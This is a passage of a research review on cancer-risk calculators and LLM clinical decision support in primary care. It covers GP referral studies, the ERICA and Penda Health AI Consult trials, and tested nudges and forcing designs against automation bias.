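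Willingness to refer seems to be a fairly stable trait. *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which 165 GPs judged written descriptions of patients with possible bowel cancer and, about a year apart, others with possible cancer of the upper gut. GPs who were keen to refer one group were also keen to refer the other, but their discrimination in one study did not predict their discrimination in the other. A high willingness to refer is not necessarily a fault. The 2022 paper cites observational research in which greater use of urgent referral in England was associated with lower mortality from common cancers.

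For the 2025 study, the team recruited 200 GPs who had not taken part in the earlier QCancer experiment and gave each one written descriptions of nine patients. Three patients had a bowel cancer risk of 1% to 2%, three of 5% to 9%, and three of 21% to 40%. The GPs rated how likely they were to refer each patient and classed the risk as negligible, low, medium or high. They then saw QCancer's score and could revise both answers.

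The researchers asked for words instead of percentages because of fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store both a number ("15%") and its gist ("this risk is high"). They mostly act on the gist, applying simple values to it such as "better safe than sorry". On this theory, a GP who sees a score of 4% for the woman may remember only that her risk was low and send her home, even though 4% is above the threshold.

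| | Unchanged | Moved down | Moved up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged risk | 65% | 24% | 11% |
| Likelihood of referral | 75% | 15% | 10% |

GPs' ratings matched the 3% threshold in 68.7% of responses before they saw the risk score and 74.7% afterwards. Agreement rose mainly because fewer GPs were uncertain and more decided not to refer. When uncertain ratings were excluded, agreement rose from 84.6% to 86.5%, just short of statistical significance.

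The study does not report discrimination or willingness before and after the score, but indirect evidence suggests that the algorithm changed GPs' judgement of risk. In a statistical model that held their judged risk and their values constant, GPs were very slightly more willing to refer after seeing the score, by 0.05 on the five-point scale. The small overall drop in referral therefore seems to have come from GPs deciding that patients were at lower risk, rather than from a new reluctance to refer patients they considered high-risk. Better discrimination would explain the closer match with the threshold, but the match doesn't prove that discrimination improved, because the study gives no separate figures for patients above and below the threshold.

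The GPs' values still predicted their decisions, and Kostopoulou and colleagues found no significant evidence that the score weakened this influence. GPs were more likely to refer if they saw more benefit to patients from referral, or thought missing a cancer was much worse than referring too many people. The benefits and harms they saw for themselves or their practices made no detectable difference, although GPs may not have wanted to admit to such motives in a survey.

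When the researchers asked the GPs how many needless referrals they would accept to find one cancer, the median answer was 33, almost exactly what the 3% threshold implies. But 17% would have accepted 90 or more. Two GPs could therefore agree that the woman's score of 2.5% was correct and still disagree about whether to refer her, and a more accurate calculator would not resolve their disagreement.

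### Trials of cancer-risk tools in general practice

Experiments that use written patient cases can't show whether risk tools lead to earlier diagnosis, and there is little evidence from working practices. The 2022 paper cites a cohort study in which GPs ordered more investigations and diagnosed more cancers after receiving risk tools. It also cites a randomised trial in which educational materials that included the tools did not shorten the time to diagnosis. Many GPs don't use the tools they have. Of the 157 GPs in the QCancer experiment, 47 knew of a calculator in their practice's software, and 19 of those never used it.

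*Future Health Today and patients at risk of undiagnosed cancer* (Chima, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a completed trial of a simpler kind of prompt. The researchers randomised Australian practices to receive either software that flagged blood results linked to cancer or a similar program for kidney disease. For a 57-year-old woman with anaemia, the cancer software might suggest repeating the blood test, testing for coeliac disease or arranging a colonoscopy. Among 7,555 patients in 40 practices, 76.0% of those flagged in practices with the cancer software had received recommended follow-up after a year, compared with 70.0% in the others. The adjusted difference was 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 7.9), so the trial did not show a benefit.

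Many more patients in the comparison practices received proper follow-up than the 30% the researchers had expected, which left much less room for improvement. The researchers also set a low bar for follow-up, which could be met by repeating an abnormal test or recording a relevant symptom. Cancer was too rare in these practices for new diagnoses to be the main outcome. The trial therefore suggests that GPs already respond to most abnormal blood results, but it doesn't show whether a score would help with a patient who has only symptoms.

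The ERICA trial in England should be a much stronger test. Every day, its software checks the records of patients aged 40 or over and uses the past year's coded symptoms and blood results to estimate their risk of six cancers: bowel, lung, bladder, kidney, ovarian, and oesophageal or stomach cancer. If any risk is 2% or more, a pop-up shows the figure when the GP opens the record. The trigger is lower than NICE's 3% threshold so that the GP can ask about other symptoms, add them, and recalculate the risk.

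Hamilton and colleagues planned to randomise practices to the software or usual care for two years from April 2022, then compare the proportion of the six cancers diagnosed at stage 1 or 2. About 35% of these cancers are caught that early. The trial needed 478 practices to have a good chance of detecting a 4.8-point improvement, and the team aimed for 530 to allow for dropouts. Skyline's *ERICA Study Powerpoint*, from the software's supplier, lists 477 participating practices, one fewer than the trial needed even without dropouts. The researchers acknowledge that a much smaller improvement would still be valuable but would take an impossibly large trial to detect. A negative result may therefore not rule out a useful benefit.

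No results from ERICA appear to be public yet. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Electronic Risk Assessment for Cancer for Patients in General Practice* (2019), lists it as completed, with publication planned for December 2025, but links to no findings. According to the ERICA team, installation and regulatory problems severely restricted the use of a related tool in an earlier feasibility trial, *Electronic clinical decision support tool for assessing stomach symptoms in primary care*.

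A newer English trial, STRIDE-RCT, will evaluate blood tests that use AI and protein measurements to look for several abdominal cancers at once. Researchers plan to recruit more than 20,000 patients aged 45 or over with symptoms such as persistent bloating, and the trial runs until October 2031, News Anyway reports. A positive result will help the GP and patient decide on an urgent referral. As with a calculator, a negative result could reassure the woman's GP too much about a cancer the test had missed or did not cover.

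### Whether the scored disease crowds out other problems

A cancer score draws attention to one disease during a visit that may be about something else. If a pop-up shows a 2.3% risk of bowel cancer for the woman, her GP has to work out why, ask more questions and decide whether to tell her the number, which leaves less time for her knee.

In *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools* (Burns, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025), 18 GPs who had used the ERICA software described its prompts as protection against missing a cancer, but said they made the consultation more complicated. One listed the prompt among the many things that "take you away from why the patient has actually come to see you". Another felt he suddenly needed "almost three heads" to follow the computer, the patient and his own thoughts. The GPs were volunteers from practices that had agreed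 to use the software, so the study may have missed GPs who disliked it more.

Some prompts gave the GPs no new information, for example when the patient was already waiting for the relevant test. The software also uses only coded symptoms, and GPs tend to code a symptom when they already think it matters. One GP said that he and his colleagues did not regularly code diarrhoea. Pop-ups are therefore least likely when a GP does not suspect the disease and most needs the prompt. If the woman's GP suspects cancer and codes her loose stools, the score rises and confirms his suspicion. If he suspects IBS and types them as free text, the score stays low and no pop-up appears, as in the earlier example of the missed thyroid test.

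No trial seems to have measured whether attention to the scored disease takes attention away from other problems. The ERICA trial comes closest. Hamilton and colleagues planned to compare the stage at diagnosis of six cancers that the software does not score, including breast and prostate cancer and melanoma. They wanted to see whether the prompts made GPs more alert to cancer in general, but the comparison could also reveal harm if those cancers were diagnosed later in practices with the software. The trial will also count scans and endoscopies, which should show whether the prompts lead to more testing. Its listed outcomes cover only cancer and the investigations for it, not other problems such as depression, thyroid disease or a painful knee.

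The 2% trigger makes it possible to test whether the pop-up draws GPs' attention away from other problems. Patients with a calculated risk of 1.9% are almost the same as patients with a risk of 2.1%, but only the second group sets off a pop-up. Researchers could compare how often GPs dealt with, for example, an overdue blood-pressure check or an abnormal thyroid result in the two groups. If GPs neglected such problems more often just above 2%, and this didn't happen in practices without the software, the pop-up would be the likely cause.

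## What happened when AI support was used in working clinics

Researchers have done three studies of AI Consult, an LLM tool that checks clinicians' notes in Penda Health's Kenyan clinics. They first reviewed records from 2024, when clinicians had to ask for its advice. In early 2025, they compared the notes of clinicians who had an automatic version with those of colleagues who did not. Later that year, they ran a randomised trial to find out whether patients did better. AI Consult improved the notes, but the trial did not show that it improved patients' health.

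### Advice on request in 2024

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. Clinicians used the AI tool in 47% of all visits during those months. The review covers only visits in which clinicians pressed the button for feedback and chose the most detailed of the four kinds.

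The reviewers saw a safety concern in 37% of the clinicians' own notes, most often an unsuitable medicine or a serious diagnosis missing from the differential. The LLM's advice followed local guidelines in 99% of visits but contained invented or inaccurate statements in 3.4%. For example, it expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision".

Clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice in 917 visits (62%). They made minor changes in 358 and major ones in 194. In one visit, the advice widened the search for a diagnosis. A clinician had assessed a child for a cough and abdominal pain. The LLM's advice included the child's long history of soiling and possible constipation. The clinician then examined the child further, added a diagnosis and started treatment.

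The reviewers judged the LLM's advice potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), including 37 with a major safety concern. The final note fully reflected the harmful advice in 25 of the 115 visits and partly reflected it in 42. Clinicians therefore seem to have adopted the harmful advice at least partly in 58% of these visits, although they changed their notes in only 38% of visits overall. Agweyu and colleagues call this an "asymmetric adoption" of harmful and beneficial advice.

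These figures don't establish that clinicians preferred harmful advice. In 37 of the harmful responses, the LLM had left out an important diagnosis. If the clinician had left it out too, the final note would match the harmful advice even though the clinician had changed nothing. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice. The reviewers also judged that the tool had removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 visits, compared with the 67 in which harmful advice reached the final note.

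### Fewer errors in the notes in 2025

In January 2025, Penda randomly gave the automatic version to about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, so both groups worked in the same neighbourhoods. Korom and colleagues then analysed 39,849 visits, comparing those handled by the 57 clinicians with the tool and the 49 without it. A panel of 108 physicians rated the written records from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which group each record came from or that the study was about AI.

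The main results cover March and April, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool. The error rates below are approximate figures that follow from the published reductions:

| Category | Visits with an error, without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
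| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

If these reductions are real, the tool prevents one diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which would be a large benefit for a tool that runs in every visit.

But some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care, because the physicians saw only the written record. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A fuller history can make the same diagnosis look better supported.

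Better record-keeping is a less convincing explanation for the change in treatment. Raters found unsuitable medicines less often in the AI group, and a prescription records what the clinician did. But the raters could judge a medicine only against the symptoms in the note, so better notes could still have affected their ratings.

Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. By GPT-4.1's ratings, clinicians with AI Consult made 21.5% fewer treatment errors, compared with 12.7% fewer by the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. Clinicians with the tool had been revising their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model, so another OpenAI model might well rate those notes highly.

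OpenAI funded the study, employed some of the researchers, and had a commercial interest in the result. It also selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Random assignment and raters who didn't know the group assignments reduce the risk of bias, but they don't solve the problem of longer notes.

The improvement came with longer visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. The gap was largest in visits where the tool ran many checks, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time responding to it. An extra 3.4 minutes would be hard to fit into a 10-minute appointment.

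Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, and about 39% responded. Of these, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who received medicines that the raters considered inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because some patients who wanted an antibiotic were satisfied with an unnecessary one.

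Penda's safety reports included one death in each group that AI Consult's advice might have prevented. In the AI group, an infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened early in the rollout, when alerts did not always appear properly, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In the other group, AI Consult flagged a young adult's chest pain and fast heartbeat, but its alerts were hidden from the clinician.

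### A trial that followed patients

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The trial included 9,691 patients who saw these officers between April and July 2025, and excluded emergencies and planned visits such as vaccinations.

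The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but it had no role in the trial's design, analysis or reporting. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failures. Neither the research assistants nor the panel knew which clinicians had AI Consult.

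| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median visit length | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Median patient satisfaction (out of 5) | 4 | 4 |

An independent review found that AI Consult had not caused any of the admissions or deaths. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are too small to rule out a rare harm.

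The notes were again rated better with AI Consult. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as great for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. The rating panel was independent of OpenAI, which makes the finding more convincing than the similar one from the earlier study. But the software helped clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may come from the LLM's writing rather than the clinician's thinking.

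Visits were only slightly longer with AI Consult this time. The middle half lasted 8 to 17 minutes with it and 7 to 17 minutes without it, a statistically significant difference. Clinicians may have become quicker at handling alerts since the earlier study, or the two teams may have measured visits differently.

### Why the adjusted result points the other way

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, with an odds ratio of about 1.08 (1 would mean no difference between the groups). Adjustment in the trial's main analysis reversed the direction of the result, giving an odds ratio of 0.77, which favours the tool.

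Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinic and individual clinician. They don't explain the reversal, but the most likely reason is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. The trial randomised clinicians, not patients, and apparently did not balance the groups within each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic had 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's, while the Pipeline clinic had 2% and 13%.

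An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 32 failures in 800 (4%) | 10 failures in 200 (5%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 failures in 200 (1%) | 10 failures in 800 (1.25%) |
| Both clinics | 34 failures in 1,000 (3.4%) | 20 failures in 1,000 (2%) |

Patients in each clinic do better with AI, but the overall failure rate is higher with AI because most of the AI group attends the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. One clinician with many patients and many failures can have a similar effect on a group's raw rate.

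The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it comes from comparing similar clinics and clinicians rather than raw totals, but it is too imprecise to show a benefit. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of treatment failure to 8% higher odds. In absolute terms, the estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

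The estimates favoured AI Consult in 14 of 16 clinics. The statistical model estimated the clinics together and pulled each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 favourable estimates are not independent evidence.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit, mainly because the researchers had planned it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few changes to routine care halve the failure rate. The rate without AI Consult was 2.0%, the same as they had assumed when they chose the trial's size, although they later say that failures were rarer than they had expected.

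### How clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. It was neutral about the remaining 4.0%.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6%.

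Clinicians responded in some way to about three-quarters of the alerts, so they were not closing them all unread. Even if the panel was right to criticise all 232 cases in which clinicians followed none of the advice, that leaves 484 unjustified responses in which they followed at least part of it. For example, if an alert told the woman's GP to ask about weight loss and order a stool test, he might order the test but not ask the question. This would count as partial adherence but leave her history incomplete.

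The 71.6% may overstate the problem. A clinician may know that a patient can't afford a test or has already refused it, and not write that down. Korom and colleagues report that some clinicians also had a habit of finishing their notes after the patient had gone to the pharmacy, which would make an alert about medicines hard to act on. Before the trial began, Penda had coached them to stop.

These alerts show that clinicians often failed to use good advice, but the sample is a poor test of automation bias. It includes only red alerts, which signal a problem, so it has no cases in which a clinician relied on a green tick.

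### Fewer patients identified as at risk of diabetes

One trial result does look like an omission error. Clinicians with AI Consult identified 1,447 of 2,904 patients (50%) as being at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.78 to 0.98).

Clinicians may have relied on the software to notice other problems. If a patient comes in with a cough and the tool doesn't flag diabetes, a clinician who relies on it may not consider the patient's weight or family history. New diagnoses of high blood pressure, another condition often unrelated to the patient's complaint, were also slightly less common with the tool (4.7% vs. 5.5% without it), though that difference could be due to chance.

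Agweyu and colleagues suggest a more favourable explanation, that the LLM may have recognised that some patients already had diabetes, which moved them out of the "at risk" group. This would have to apply to about 135 patients to explain the whole gap. But the published counts of patients with a diabetes diagnosis are almost identical, at 32 with AI Consult and 33 without. The explanation could still be right if those counts leave out people who already knew they had diabetes.

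Chance is also a serious possibility. The researchers made nine comparisons of prescribing and of how clinicians managed particular conditions, and did not adjust for the number of comparisons. If the tool had no effect on any of these outcomes and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one statistically significant result.

The trial therefore can't establish an omission effect. Any such effect would probably have had small consequences, because clinicians tested only 5% to 6% of the patients they identified as at risk. At that rate, identifying 135 more patients would have led to seven or eight more tests. Researchers could investigate further by running AI Consult on the other group's notes and comparing how many risk factors the two groups recorded in visits where AI Consult raised no concern about diabetes.

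### Why better notes may not make patients measurably healthier

Most mistakes in primary care do not make a patient visibly worse within two weeks. In the 2025 study, raters found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without AI Consult, but only 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure.

A rough calculation shows that reducing diagnostic errors might prevent few treatment failures. Suppose an error doubles a patient's risk of treatment failure, and AI Consult cuts the share of visits with an error from 34.5% to 29%. If the failure rate is 2.00% without the tool, it would be 1.92% with it. That is less than one failure prevented per 1,000 patients, far too few for this trial to detect.

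Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, similarly explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary-care patients have conditions that get better without much treatment, so even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may barely change their outcomes. Hospital admissions and deaths are so rare that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on them.

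Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that Penda's care was already good, which left less to improve. Penda had audited and coached its clinicians for years, and Korom and colleagues report that an earlier rule-based system helped raise the clinicians' adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Good existing care can only be part of the explanation, since the raters still found treatment errors in about half of the visits.

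The comparison group may also have learned from AI Consult. Clinicians in both groups worked side by side and could discuss their patients. The on-request version had been available at all the clinics in 2024, so many clinicians in the comparison group had probably used it before the trial. If they remembered what they had learned from it, the trial would underestimate the tool's benefit.

The patients were also very different from many who visit a GP in a richer country. Only 1.5% were over 55, 38% were under 18, and 60% had a fever or an infection. The 57-year-old woman with bowel trouble would have been unusual in this trial, and if her clinician had mistaken her cancer for IBS, 14 days would probably have been too short for anyone to find out. The trial therefore provides very little evidence on whether AI support helps or harms patients with a slow, serious disease.

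### Other tools in ordinary practice

Evidence from other tools also shows changes in care more often than better health. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) reviewed studies of AI tools that clinicians used in routine primary or outpatient care. Its search covered work published from 2011 to 2025, so it could not include the Kenyan trial. Yesil (2026) summarizes the review's results in *Primary Care AI Fails to Improve Patient Outcomes*.

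The review included only 10 studies. A tool that reads electrocardiograms raised the odds of a new diagnosis of a weakly pumping heart by about a third. A tool that searched records for signs of dementia did not increase diagnoses. Two trials measured outcomes important to patients, and neither found a benefit. In one trial of people with muscle and joint problems, physical function was better with usual care.

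Two trials can't support a conclusion as strong as Yesil's, that software of this kind "adds cost and noise without adding value" if it doesn't improve health. They show that a benefit is unproven, and the tools were too different for one's failure to predict another's. A second review, *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (2026), found 11 studies, of which eight reported effects on clinicians and only five reported effects on patients.

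A broader review of 54 randomised trials, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026), is more positive. Ten of its 14 trials of predictive or decision-support tools favoured AI. This count doesn't show how large the benefits were, and most of healthcare is unlike a short GP visit. In the trials with neutral or mixed results, the tool often interrupted clinicians with alerts they had to answer. One such tool found many diagnoses that seemed to be missing from patients' records, but clinicians accepted few of its alerts and quality of care did not significantly improve. This resembles what happened with the red alerts in Kenya.

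A recent trial of certified software tested diagnosis more directly, but with written cases. European regulators have cleared Prof. Valmed, an LLM product, for medical diagnosis, as RheumNow reports. In the ALLIANCE trial, Kremer, Knitza and colleagues gave 82 physicians from seven hospitals difficult rheumatology cases. The physicians first gave a diagnosis alone, then looked for help from either Prof. Valmed or their usual sources. The results come from a preprint that has not yet gone through peer review, and Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the main figures:

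| | Prof. Valmed | Usual sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct diagnosis after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Prof. Valmed helped physicians as much as their usual sources did, in less than half the time. A GP who saved almost two minutes could use that time to examine the patient or explain when to return. But faster advice may also encourage doctors to stop sooner. Yesil Science warns of "rapid, highly confident errors", and the researchers reported overconfidence and over-reliance. However, physicians using Prof. Valmed were no more confident and no less accurate than the others, so the trial does not show that the software made their errors worse.

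The software's first diagnosis was correct in 33.3% of cases, the same accuracy as the physicians who used it, according to ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease*. The physicians may have mostly copied its answers, or they may have rejected some of its mistakes and an equal number of its correct answers. The averages don't show which. The cases were also unlike ordinary primary care, where most patients with sore joints do not have a rare rheumatic disease.

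### Learning and skill loss over months

A tool that clinicians use every day may also change how well they work without it. Korom and colleagues found signs that clinicians were learning. The share of visits with a red first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts but stayed at 45% to 50% among those who could not, so a change in the software probably doesn't explain the drop.

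The first check in each category runs before the clinician gets any advice on it, so a fall in red results on these first checks suggests that clinicians had begun to avoid mistakes without prompting. The researchers found a similar fall in the history alone, which comes first in the visit, when earlier alerts have had little chance to help. One clinician said that the tool "sharpens my skills".

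Clinicians may have learned, in part, how to avoid triggering alerts. For example, a clinician can prevent a red alert about missing vital signs by entering a temperature she would previously have measured but not recorded, which improves her documentation but not her diagnosis. Not all clinicians improved. Those who left the most red alerts unresolved were doing worse towards the end of the study, and the researchers suspect they had lost interest in the tool.

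The main evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen. Agweyu and colleagues cite an observational study at several centres by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which raised the possibility that endoscopists lose skill after using such software. The study did not randomly assign endoscopists to use AI, so other changes over the same period, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some of the effect.

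The two tools also give doctors different kinds of practice. Polyp software points to the suspicious spot while the doctor is still looking, so the doctor may get less practice at finding polyps unaided. AI Consult comments after the clinician has written something down, so the clinician still makes a first attempt and then gets feedback, which seems more likely to build skill than to erode it. A GP who asks an LLM for a list of diagnoses before thinking of any is more like the doctor using polyp software.

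Fewer red first checks also don't show what clinicians would do without the tool. A clinician who expects a check may work more carefully or may leave some of the work to the tool, and nobody can tell which habits will last until it is turned off. Penda may already have the data to find out. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so if the researchers assigned the clinicians to new groups, some of those who had used AI Consult for ten weeks would have lost access to it. Researchers could compare the notes these clinicians wrote afterwards with those of colleagues who had never had the automatic version.

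## Tested ways to keep clinicians checking and looking further

The woman's GP needs a reason to doubt an LLM when he is about to accept a wrong answer from it, and a reason to ask another question when he is about to stop at IBS although she also has a thyroid problem. Most of the remedies researchers have tested with clinicians address the acceptance of wrong answers. A good remedy also has to keep the GP willing to accept correct advice, because if he learns to distrust everything the LLM suggests, he will reject suggestions that would have helped him.

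### A traffic light for doubtful advice

The team that found AI-trained physicians did worse with flawed advice has since tested a way to protect them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three cases. They randomly assigned physicians to see the recommendations alone or with a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to decide.

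The nudge had two parts. The first was a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was meant to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second was an accuracy rating and a traffic light for the particular case. To produce these, three LLMs from different developers rated the recommendation, and the software averaged their ratings. The plan that the team registered before the trial, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces under the same title, names Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as the raters and defines the colours:

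| Colour | Average confidence of the three LLMs | Intended message |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests | Check this with particular care |
| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100% | Stay alert |
| Green | 100% | The models agree, but the usual safety warning still applies |

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 90%. If the three models are 95%, 90% and 70% confident in a recommendation, the average is 85% and the light is red. If they are 100%, 100% and 97% confident, the average is 99% and the light is still orange. Under this rule, green would probably be rare and much good advice would come with an orange light. A GP who saw orange for nearly every patient might stop noticing it.

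Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial's abstract gives this only as an average over all six cases, without separate results for wrong and correct advice. If the nudge made no difference when the advice was correct, it must have raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was wrong. If it also made physicians doubt correct advice and lowered their scores by 3 points in those cases, the gain when the advice was wrong must have been about 18 points.

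This matters because advice in practice should be wrong much less often than half the time. Suppose it is wrong in 10% of cases. A nudge that raises scores by 15 points in those cases and doesn't change the rest raises the average by 1.5 points. A nudge that raises scores by 18 points in those cases but lowers them by 3 in the other 90% lowers the average by about one point. Both nudges would have produced the same result in this trial, where half the advice was wrong.

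The abstract gives no figures for time either. A GP can read a traffic light in a second or two, so most of the extra time would go to the checking that a red light prompts. The registered plan allowed about 75 minutes for the six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, so physicians had time to respond to a warning that a GP might have to ignore.

The traffic light may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. The three models had not made the planted ones themselves, so they may have recognised them easily. If ChatGPT made a mistake on its own, all three might share it and rate it highly. The models also can't make up for facts missing from the note, such as weight loss that the GP never asked about.

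Because physicians saw both parts of the nudge together, the trial can't show whether the accuracy figure helped. Physicians may not respond to such figures as the researchers intended. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 37 physicians to judge how LLMs and other physicians had analysed nine clinical cases. The physicians rated models with higher test scores as more capable, but each further gain in score raised their opinion less. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the mistakes on a test but may do little to change a physician's opinion of the model.

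### Committing to a diagnosis first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they have to think instead of accepting the first answer. In medicine, this can be a checklist, a pause before the final diagnosis, or an instruction to rule out one alternative. The simplest version with an AI tool is to make the doctor commit to a diagnosis before the tool shows its own.

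The experiment that made this idea popular in research on AI, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), was about meals rather than patients. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI system offered suggestions with explanations, but picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

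| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the same wrong ingredient as the AI | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. Overall accuracy stayed almost unchanged, which suggests people also made slightly less use of correct suggestions. Accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, according to a rough calculation from these averages. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other.

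People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted the system more and were keener to use it tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. A clinic that chose a tool by asking doctors which they liked best might therefore pick one that makes mistakes harder to catch. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy it made the best overall swap in 11% of meals with forcing and 2% without. For the others, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be chance.

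Results with clinicians have been less encouraging. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told everyone that the AI system had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. In the experiment, it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer.

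Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, participants who had committed first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who had seen the AI's answer first. This gap could be due to chance, since each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, but it provides no evidence that having to commit first protected participants from the AI's errors.

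Part of the explanation is that participants became less confident in their first answers as the AI deteriorated, although those answers did not become significantly less accurate. They then gave up some correct answers after seeing the AI disagree. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. The accuracy figure in the nudge trial could have the same effect if it is high enough.

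The experiment was an extreme test, because few clinical tools go from 90% accuracy to zero in 40 cases. The last block also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, which could have confused people regardless of the AI's advice. But forcing has also failed elsewhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

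Forcing clinicians to answer first also takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, which compared an LLM as first and second opinion, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion spent an average of 688 seconds on each case, compared with 631 for those who saw it first. The 57-second difference could be chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. A GP's whole discussion of the woman's knee might take 92 seconds.

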